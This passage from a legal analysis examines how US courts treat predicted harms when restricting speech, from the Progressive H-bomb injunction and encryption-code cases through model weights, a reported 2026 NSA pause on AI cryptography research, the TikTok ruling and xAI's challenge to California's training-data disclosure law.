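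The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers "restricted data": all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some data on nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not mention where the data came from, so a writer who works something out from library books can produce restricted data without seeing a secret document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act forbids people to disclose restricted data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

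Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* on 26 March 1979 (Warren, 1979). He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he found that it contained vital concepts that were not publicly available, as the physicist Hans Bethe had stated in an affidavit. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner.

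The defendants replied that the information was fairly easy to obtain and that other countries would eventually have the bomb. Warren noted that only five countries had one, about 26 years after the first American test. He added that a delay can matter a great deal, since Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons had come too late to change the outcome of the war.

Warren also had to explain why *The Progressive* should lose when the *Times* had won. The Pentagon Papers dealt with events three to twenty years old, and in his reading the government had shown little more than that publication might be embarrassing. Most importantly, no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had applied to them.

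### The cost of each mistake

Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights and impose what he believed was the first restraint of its kind in American history. A mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". Deaths are irreversible, whereas legislatures can repeal a bad law and courts can correct a judge's error.

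Warren weighed the two sides' interests, though the doctrine of prior restraint is designed to keep judges from doing so. Courts presume prior restraints invalid partly because officials tend to overstate dangers, and a judge who weighs each case afresh may be too ready to believe them. Warren could weigh the two sides anyway because he was deciding on a preliminary injunction, and American judges compare the harm each side would suffer when they decide on one in any kind of dispute.

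Warren did not use Alexy's weight formula, but under it a serious restraint based on merely plausible evidence of annihilation would be disproportionate, like the training ban in the earlier example. Two parts of his reasoning could change that result. First, he ranked the right to life above freedom of the press, because people must be alive to enjoy a free press. If life counts twice as much, the result is a stalemate and the injunction may stand. Second, he played down the burden on the magazine. The government wanted to remove only technical passages, and he saw no reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. If that makes the restraint moderate, the result is again a stalemate.

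But he was inconsistent about the burden. He wrote in the opinion that an injunction would curtail the magazine's rights in a "drastic and substantial fashion", but concluded in his formal findings that the defendants would not be substantially harmed.

Warren never estimated how likely the article was to lead to annihilation. For that to happen, some country would have had to use it to build a bomb sooner, and then start or provoke a nuclear war that would not otherwise have occurred. He had good evidence that the article could speed up a weapons programme, but for the later steps he had little more than warnings from the Secretaries of State and Defense. A judge who compares only the size of two possible mistakes will side with the state whenever it can name a large enough disaster. The German judges in the CERN case guarded against this by requiring a coherent account of how the harm would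 come about. The American government could have met that requirement, because hydrogen bombs were known to work.

Warren also relaxed the standard he said the government had met. Although he found that publication would cause direct and immediate damage, elsewhere he wrote only of a "likelihood" of such injury and said the article "could possibly" help. He compared the article to a report on troop movements, reasoning that a nuclear war can now start without warning. The comparison is weak because an enemy who learns where a troopship is can sink it the same day, while a country that reads about a hydrogen bomb still needs years to build one, however quickly wars begin.

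The judge was plainly uneasy about the result. Before he issued the injunction, he offered to appoint five mediators, two of them weapons scientists and two from the media. The Federation of American Scientists, a group of scientists concerned with security policy, had urged the two sides to settle out of court and warned that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, could lead to similar conflicts.

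### How the case ended

The injunction made it hard for the editors to defend themselves in public. In a June 1979 talk archived by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter who had not been in touch with the magazine had spent a week in public libraries and then published an article on thermonuclear weapons. The defence submitted the article to the appeals court as evidence that there was no secret left to protect, but Knoll said the court's order did not even allow him to say whether it was accurate.

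In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter contained much of the same information as Morland's article, and the government dropped its case. *The H-Bomb Case* reports that the restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days. *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

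The appeals court never ruled on the injunction, so Warren's decision is the view of a single trial judge and no other court has to follow it. The way the case ended also weakens his comparison of mistakes. He described a choice between a free press and human survival, but the injunction could only delay disclosure until somebody else worked out the same things. Under a proportionality test, the injunction stopped being suitable once the letter appeared.

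### Source code as speech

A computer program can do its work as soon as someone runs it, whereas someone who reads an article about a weapon still has to build the weapon. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. Putting such software on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method and wanted to publish it as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system was therefore a prior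 restraint on speech, and it was invalid because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision, and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

The government had argued that code is different because it controls a machine. The majority answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech. The dissenting judge regarded encryption code mainly as a tool. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in 2000 and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not a precedent, though other judges may find its reasoning persuasive.

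*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which is in the Midwest. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The government let him export the programs in a printed book but required a licence for the electronic version. A trial court ruled that the code was too functional to count as speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which the First Amendment protects even though most people cannot read one.

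The Sixth Circuit held that source code has both an expressive and a functional side, and that the government may regulate the functional side under intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. The court did not decide whether national security justified the export rules. It sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had since changed.

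The lower standard applies because a state that restricts a program may object only to what a computer will do with it, whereas restrictions on a pamphlet are usually about what readers will think. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit in New York used this distinction to uphold an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected films. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but anyone could use it without understanding the code, and the order targeted its ability to unlock films.

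### Research papers

A paper about AI is speech in the ordinary sense. *Bernstein* and *Junger* extended protection to source code because it resembles the equations and explanations in such a paper, so the paper must have at least as much protection. If Congress banned papers that explain how to remove a model's safeguards, the ban would single out speech by its content, and courts would apply strict scrutiny. If the law let officials block a paper before publication, the government would also have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard, and a general fear of catastrophe would fall far short of it.

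The government could cite *The Progressive*, but it would have no counterpart to the Atomic Energy Act, which Warren considered the most vital difference between that case and the Pentagon Papers case, although he added that he would have granted the injunction even without the Act. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would be hard to draft. Physicists can say fairly clearly which data concern nuclear weapon design, whereas a method that makes a model better at planning an attack may also make it better at planning a clinical trial. A law that covered everything dangerous would therefore cover much of ordinary AI research.

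A better argument for the government comes from the Ninth Circuit's remark about spoken commands. AI agents now act on instructions in plain English. If a paper describes a new attack on computer systems in enough detail, a reader may be able to give it to an agent and have the agent carry out the attack. That reader might need only a subscription to an AI service, whereas Warren thought Morland's article dangerous even though its readers would need a whole industry to use it. A court might then treat part of the paper as functional, as the Sixth Circuit treated source code. No court has done so, and the Ninth Circuit majority would have rejected the idea because it would mean that every improvement in AI reduced the protection of ordinary prose.

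### Model weights

Weights are harder to classify. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they differ from source code in the respect that mattered to the courts, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes or can read the weights. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin to understand how a medium-sized model works internally. On this view, weights resemble machine code, the ones and zeros that a computer produces from source code, and people do not generally regard machine code as human expression.

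However, the First Amendment can protect something that humans cannot read. Nobody can read the data on a film disc, but the disc reproduces a work that somebody made, so a ban on the disc is a ban on the film. Weights produce new text in response to each user rather than storing a finished work, and the developer never sees most of that text. A developer who compares weights to a disc therefore has to show that the model's output is also speech.

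Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects AI output. He argues that people have a right to receive information from any source, including a machine. He bases this on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that Americans could receive communist propaganda from abroad without first having to tell the post office that they wanted it. He also argues that developers make choices like a newspaper editor's when they select training data, set the goals of training and decide what the model should refuse to do. Here he relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court treated the way social media companies select posts as protected editorial activity. Paradis (2024) also relies on *Moody* to argue that rules aimed at language models raise urgent First Amendment questions.

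Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reject that premise in *Intentionally Unintentional*, arguing that output is not speech because a model has no intentions. But even if Barthold is right about output, it does not follow that developers may publish weights. If a state forbids their release, people can still use the model through a company's website and receive the information there. Barthold could answer with *Smith v. California* (1959), where the Court refused to hold a bookseller strictly liable for obscene books because he would then have stocked fewer books of every kind. Barthold takes the case to mean that the state may not close off the channels through which information reaches the public. A ban on releasing weights closes a channel that is important for users who do not want a company to see their questions or decide which ones a model may answer. Abundance Institute's *Public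 Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to a federal inquiry into open models, likewise holds that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication and use.

Barthold himself accepts that the state can regulate an AI company's cybersecurity. A law requiring developers to protect unreleased weights from theft should therefore survive on either view.

The level of scrutiny would depend largely on why the government wanted to stop the release. If it feared that a model could break into computers by itself, its reason would concern what the model does, and under *Junger* and *Corley* a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most. If it feared that users would learn from the model how to make a pathogen, the restriction would look much more like one on content, and a court that regarded output as speech might apply strict scrutiny. The government could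 therefore find it harder to regulate the danger that sounds worse. Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights as such, since a file that nobody can read does little to communicate the developer's ideas. Barthold's argument becomes stronger the more openly a law targets what people can learn from a model.

Regulators have so far had reason to avoid the question. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced models' weights, but it exempted weights that developers had published. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

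### The cryptography pause of 2026

In late 2026 the US government and the leading AI companies disagreed over research that could be dangerous to publish. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods.

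The statement did not mention a pause. But Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, had asked both companies to stop such research. Only a small team coordinating closely with the agency was to do any further work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all complied.

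A company can decline a government request without breaking the law, so a company that agrees gives up its freedom voluntarily. No judge has to find, as Warren did, that the danger is real. The government has gotten results with requests before. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The journals held the papers back while scientists argued about them. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared that year.

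The First Amendment still applies if a government request is really a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship even though the commission could not ban books. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not coerce them in order to suppress speech.

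There is some evidence on each side of that line. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the government was right to make decisions about research into code-breaking, which suggests that his company agreed freely. But VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models before release, and compares the arrangement to a "secret regulatory regime". A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may not feel free to refuse. If the companies do not complain, hardly anyone else can. An outside cryptographer who wanted to read the results would have to prove that the company withheld them because of pressure from the NSA and not out of its own caution.

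The NSA is reportedly considering stricter rules, but Reuters could not establish whether the agency intends them to be binding. A binding order to stop running experiments would restrict conduct more than speech, so the First Amendment would offer less protection against it. A binding requirement to show the agency significant findings before publishing them would be a prior restraint if researchers had to wait for its permission.

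Security clearances might be the most effective measure, because recipients normally agree in writing to keep secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval, and let the government take his profits. A researcher with a clearance could therefore lose much of the protection that the Pentagon Papers standard gives journalists. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might not even be allowed to see their own work once the government had classified it.

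*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts caution about disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The companies cited her in their joint statement. In her view, people can trust a cipher only because experts have tried to break it and failed. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Reuters quoted Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, making a similar point: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

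The history of the hydrogen bomb article supports them, since a newspaper reader who pursued the subject as a hobby defeated the injunction in about six months. But Warren's point about time is stronger here than it was in 1979. Delaying publication of a weakness gives banks, governments and companies time to replace the affected cryptography, after which publication would do them much less harm. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

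This justifies a delay in publication better than a pause in research. As long as researchers keep looking, defenders can learn which systems to replace first. The best argument for pausing research too is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, which would mean American researchers were making discoveries for China. Goldwasser assumes that adversaries would make those discoveries anyway. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If those estimates are right, a pause would have to be short to keep rivals from overtaking the researchers whose work it was meant to protect.

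## The TikTok ruling and how US courts treat predicted harm

American judges require near certainty of harm before they stop a newspaper from publishing. The Supreme Court required much less in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (January 2025), when it unanimously upheld a law that could shut down TikTok, one of the country's most popular platforms, because of what the Chinese government might do with it.

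TikTok, an app for sharing short videos, had more than 170 million users in the United States. Its parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China, where the law requires it to assist the state's intelligence work and give the state access to private data. In 2024 Congress barred companies in the United States from distributing, maintaining or updating the app after 19 January 2025 unless its American business had been separated from Chinese control. TikTok said a sale by the deadline was commercially impossible. The US government did not dispute this, so the law amounted to a ban.

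The government gave two reasons for the law. China could collect sensitive data about Americans, and it could secretly use TikTok's recommendation algorithm to change what they saw.

### Choosing the tier

The justices first considered whether the First Amendment applied. The law regulated who controlled a company, and TikTok could not name a case in which the Court had treated such a rule as a direct regulation of speech. But an effective ban plainly burdened the people who used the app to express themselves. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that it did, because choosing and arranging posts is expression. Neither an AI developer nor the government can therefore cite the ruling to settle whether limits on a company's structure or operations count as limits on speech.

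The Court then applied intermediate scrutiny because neither the law's wording nor the concern about data depended on what anyone said on TikTok. The company could not have avoided the law by showing different videos.

The concern about manipulation was harder to call content-neutral, since it was about what people would see. The Court did not rule on that concern. It found that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone, and cited a House report that dealt overwhelmingly with that subject. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not endorsed the manipulation rationale, and wrote that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion."

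*TikTok* suggests that a legislature worried about both what AI models do and what people learn from them should build its record around the first concern.

### Trusting Congress's forecast

TikTok hardly disputed how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to spy. The Court answered that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions.

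That rule comes from a dispute over a law that required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. Congress had predicted that many stations would otherwise fail. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court said that legislators often have to make predictions without complete evidence, but it sent the case back because the record contained too little evidence. When the case returned in 1997, the Court upheld the law, asking only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

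The prediction about TikTok met that standard even if China had never used ByteDance to obtain American users' data. Chinese law allowed the government to demand the data, and the record showed that China had spent years gathering large datasets about Americans. The justices did not ask how likely China was to use TikTok this way.

TikTok proposed several milder measures, including disclosure, limits on data sharing, and a security agreement that ByteDance had negotiated with the government in 2021 and 2022. Intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the mildest effective measure. Gorsuch still examined some of the alternatives, and reasoned that a warning to users would not protect the other people in their phone contacts and that penalties for TikTok's American staff would not deter Chinese agents.

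The U.S. Supreme Court ruled a week after hearing argument and limited the reach of its decision. It said that it should be cautious in cases involving new technology, and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

### Teaching law to terrorist groups

Fifteen years earlier, the Court had accepted a much less direct prediction of harm. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist. According to the ICRC's *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a human rights organisation, five other organisations and two American citizens challenged the law. They wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish state, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and petition the United Nations.

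In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to apply intermediate scrutiny, arguing that the challenged law regulated conduct. The majority refused because the plaintiffs would be punished for communicating a message. It applied what it called a more demanding standard, without saying whether this was strict scrutiny, and the government still won by six votes to three.

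The majority described several ways peaceful lessons could lead to violence. The PKK might open negotiations to gain time and then attack again. Outside help might make the group look legitimate, which would bring in recruits and money. Turkey, an American ally, might cooperate less against terrorism. As evidence, the majority cited a finding by Congress that any contribution to such groups furthers their crimes, a State Department official's affidavit, and a book describing how the PKK had once suspended and later resumed its armed struggle. It said that requiring hard proof would be "dangerous", because officials trying to prevent attacks must often rely on informed judgment.

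Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, wrote that the government's evidence was about money and goods, and that nobody had explained how a group could turn lessons in human rights law into weapons. He added that people can misuse almost any knowledge, so if informed speculation about misuse were enough, the government could forbid the teaching of any subject whenever national security was at stake. AI researchers could make the same objection to a ban on teaching or publishing their methods.

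### Proof about video games

A year later, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court rejected California's prediction that violent video games would harm children. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link, but argued that under *Turner* its legislature could predict one from competing studies. Justice Antonin Scalia answered for the majority that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. California was restricting speech because of its content, so its burden was much higher.

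Scalia found the studies unpersuasive. In one of them, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert had also conceded that Bugs Bunny cartoons had similar effects, yet California did not restrict cartoons. The majority considered that inconsistency enough to defeat the law by itself. TikTok later made a similar objection, that other apps could collect just as much data, but the Court rejected it because Congress may address a problem in stages.

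*Brown* was the first free speech case in which the Court used the phrase "direct causal link", according to *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*. The Court had required less in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), where it upheld a ban on selling magazines with nude pictures to minors even though researchers agreed that nobody had demonstrated a causal link to harm (Washington Legal Foundation, 2011). It required only a rational basis because it regarded the magazines as obscene for minors and therefore unprotected.

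### What separates the rulings

| Ruling | Predicted harm | Who predicted it | Review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) | Peaceful training helps terrorists | Congress and the State Department | More demanding than intermediate | Law upheld |
| *Brown* (2011) | Violent games make minors aggressive | California's legislature | Strict | Law struck down |
| *TikTok* (2025) | China obtains Americans' data | Congress and the executive | Intermediate | Law upheld |

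The tier of scrutiny cannot explain all three results, because the ban on training terrorist groups survived demanding review. National security seems to matter more. The appeals court in the TikTok case assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. Gorsuch seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he would have upheld it "whatever the appropriate tier". The tier was decisive in *Brown*, which did not involve national security, because it was the Court's reason for refusing to defer.

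Who made the forecast also matters, but less than the table suggests. Congress has also lost when it restricted speech for reasons unrelated to security. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Court struck down a federal law on sexually explicit cable channels. *Brown*'s rule that the government bears the risk of uncertainty comes from that case. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals.

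Breyer's apparent change of sides between the two earlier cases makes more sense in light of how much each law restricted. He demanded specific evidence in the PKK case, where the law threatened people with prison for teaching peaceful politics. In *Brown*, where the law prevented teenagers from buying certain games without a parent's help, he would have deferred to California, and he cited the PKK ruling from which he had dissented. He wrote in *Brown* that he would ask whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the benefits. This is close to Alexy's second law, under which a more serious interference needs more certain premises. The majority did not reason this way in either case.

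German judges require less proof when the predicted harm is larger, but none of the three majorities stated such a rule. In the US, the size of the harm helps the government show that its aim is important or compelling, but no formula then lowers the evidence required. The majority in the terrorism case mentioned the weight of the security interests, but the main reason it gave for accepting less evidence was that information about such threats is hard to obtain. The trial judge in *The Progressive* came closer to the German view.

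### The trouble with deference

Deference on national security lets a government restrict rights by invoking a danger it has not proved. One of the worst American examples is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court accepted the military's claim that Japanese Americans on the West Coast were a threat and upheld their exclusion from the area. Later evidence showed that government lawyers had withheld intelligence that contradicted the claim.

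Sceptics can also point to what happened after the TikTok ruling. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) describes how the app went dark in the United States and returned almost at once. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement during 2025. If the danger was serious enough to justify closing the platform, it is hard to see why the government could wait so long.

Defenders of judicial deference reply that judges do not receive security briefings and cannot question foreign intelligence services. They add that no one can prove in advance what an adversary will do, so a court that required proof might have to wait until an attack had happened.

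The case for deferring to the government is stronger when it predicts harm than when it relies on secret evidence. In *TikTok*, the government filed classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not see, and the Court decided the case on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch approved because he thought people should be able to answer the evidence against them. If officials had secret tests showing that an AI model was dangerous, a court following this example would uphold a restriction only if the public evidence was sufficient.

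The argument from expertise is also weaker for AI. Intelligence agencies know more about China's spying than TikTok or the judges do, but a developer usually knows more about its own models than the government does. The government could answer that the law should require disclosure because relying on the developer's word is risky. That answer would justify a disclosure requirement more easily than a ban based on what officials suspect.

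### Congress and catastrophic AI risk

If a federal limit on training did not restrict speech, courts would normally apply rational-basis review, and speculation about the harm would be enough. If a court found that the limit burdened speech but was content-neutral, *Turner* would require reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

A forecast of AI catastrophe would be harder to defend than the forecast about TikTok. TikTok's data existed and China had the legal power to demand them, so the main uncertainty was whether it would. For AI, Congress would have to explain every step from a loss of control to mass deaths, and the break-ins of 2026 are evidence only for the first step. Congress could instead rely on the danger that agents will attack computer systems, even if many members feared something worse. The Court upheld the TikTok law on the better-supported of two reasons, and it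 could do the same for an AI law. But the narrower harm would then have to justify the whole restriction, including any halt to training.

A national security argument would most help the government defend an AI law that dealt with foreign governments, for example by protecting model weights from Chinese theft. It would help less if the law were meant to prevent accidents at American laboratories. The U.S. Supreme Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups to domestic organisations. The government could argue that a model able to disable power grids threatens national security wherever its developer is based, but no court has decided whether that argument warrants the same deference as in cases about foreign threats.

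Under *Brown*, the government would have to prove harm to defend a law that restricted what models may tell users. It could cite the terrorism case, which also concerned knowledge that someone might misuse. But the people who would have received that knowledge belonged to groups with a record of killing, whereas most users of an AI model have no connection with violence.

### A state's forecast

State governments would find it harder to claim this deference. They do not conduct foreign policy and seldom have access to the intelligence that judges assume federal officials have seen. The opinions in *TikTok* and *Humanitarian Law Project* also repeatedly refer to the judgment of Congress and the executive, which share responsibility for national defence.

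Courts can also compare a state's law with what other states have done. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Massachusetts law that kept people from standing near the entrances of abortion clinics. It struck the law down because the state had not seriously considered milder measures that had worked elsewhere. In *TikTok*, the justices distinguished *McCullen*, finding that the federal government had not ignored less restrictive approaches already proven effective. If one state banned an AI practice and another had managed the same risk with reporting or testing, the first would have to explain why it could not do the same.

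Courts sometimes accept state and local forecasts. The Court rejected California's prediction in *Brown* because strict scrutiny applied, not because a state had made it. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), it let a small city limit where adult cinemas could open, even though the city had relied on nearby Seattle's experience instead of its own studies. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed in *Brown* only that California's law was too vague, warned his colleagues against hastily dismissing legislators' judgment about new technology. A state could cite his warning to defend a content-neutral AI law, but it would still need evidence. Unlike Renton, it might not be able to point to a place where the harm had already occurred.

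## Challenges to state AI laws in US courts

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the American rules for them come from the states. Courts give less weight to a state's forecasts of harm than to those of Congress. Opponents have begun to challenge state AI laws, so far in cases about training data, faked election videos, sexual images and discrimination. No court weighed a catastrophic harm in these rulings, but they still matter for laws against catastrophic risk because they help settle how strictly judges will review a state law that requires an AI company to publish something or limits what an AI system may produce.

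### The summary of training data

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer a generative AI system in the state to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the datasets came from, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted works or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law sets no penalties of its own, but a legislative analysis cited in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) predicted that the state would enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

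xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that publishing its trade secrets would take its property, and that the law is too vague to follow. It also says California is targeting its viewpoints, because the state wants to expose biased data and so influence what Grok tells people.

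The company asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law against it during the case. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win. Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, denied the request on 4 March 2026. Long extracts from his order appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

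Bernal first had to decide whether the summary was commercial speech. A law that tells a company what to say regulates the content of its speech, so courts normally apply strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. A list of datasets is not an advertisement, but the Ninth Circuit also treats a required disclosure as commercial if it gives people information about a transaction they have made or might make. Bernal thought the summary required by AB 2013 did this because it helps people choose between models. Someone who wants answers to medical questions, for example, may want to know whether the developer used medical data.

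He rejected the argument about viewpoints. xAI had quoted a remark about biased data, but the remark came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the statute suggested a plan to influence what models say.

Judge Bernal then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. The more lenient comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a dispute over lawyers' advertising. It allows a state to require a business to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries met this description, and xAI had named *Zauderer* as the right test for commercial speech. But the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside cases about misleading advertisements, so Bernal applied the intermediate scrutiny of *Central Hudson*,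 the energy advertising case.

Under that test, Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He was less sure that California had asked for no more than it needed, and thought later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. The vagueness claim also fell short, partly because xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

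California's victory is therefore provisional, because at trial the state would have to prove that its law satisfies *Central Hudson*.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a brief that called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. It wants strict scrutiny. In its reply brief, according to Popular AI, it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answered that xAI had not identified a single trade secret it would have to reveal, and asked for a more lenient test than Bernal had used.

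Several organisations support the state. The brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed standard whenever a law promotes accurate information about commercial products. A coalition brief publicised by S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group, compares the summary to the ingredient list on a food label. The comparison works for basic facts about a dataset but is less convincing on trade secrets, because identifying a good data source may give a rival most of what it wants to know, whereas an ingredient list rarely reveals the recipe.

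The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court until the appeal is over.

Nine days before the hearing, another Ninth Circuit panel had decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a similar dispute about climate reports. California's SB 253 requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish reports on how climate change could affect their finances. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in 2023, and business groups sued to block them (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

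The majority treated a company's figures for its own emissions and those from the energy it buys as commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that such figures "function like product warnings in capital markets". These requirements probably pass intermediate scrutiny. The judges relied partly on studies in which companies required to report cut their emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent.

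The other requirements probably fail. SB 253 also requires companies to disclose emissions from elsewhere in their supply chains and from customers' use of their products. The majority thought these disclosures too remote from a company's own business to count as commercial speech, and applied strict scrutiny to them and to the climate-risk reports. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, those reports require predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, as well as judgments about how a company should respond to climate change. The majority thought that through them the state was making companies express subjective opinions on a politically contested subject within the state's own framework.

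This ruling was also on a preliminary injunction, one judge dissented in part, and a larger panel could rehear the case. If the ruling stands, it should help California defend AB 2013, which mostly requires developers to disclose facts about their own work. xAI could reply that some of the twelve topics involve judgment, because whether copyright protects the material in a dataset can be a hard legal question. xAI could also compare data collected from other people's websites to emissions from a supplier's factories. But a developer has its datasets and can examine them, whereas a company reporting on its supply chain has to ask its suppliers or estimate.

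### Statements about catastrophic risk

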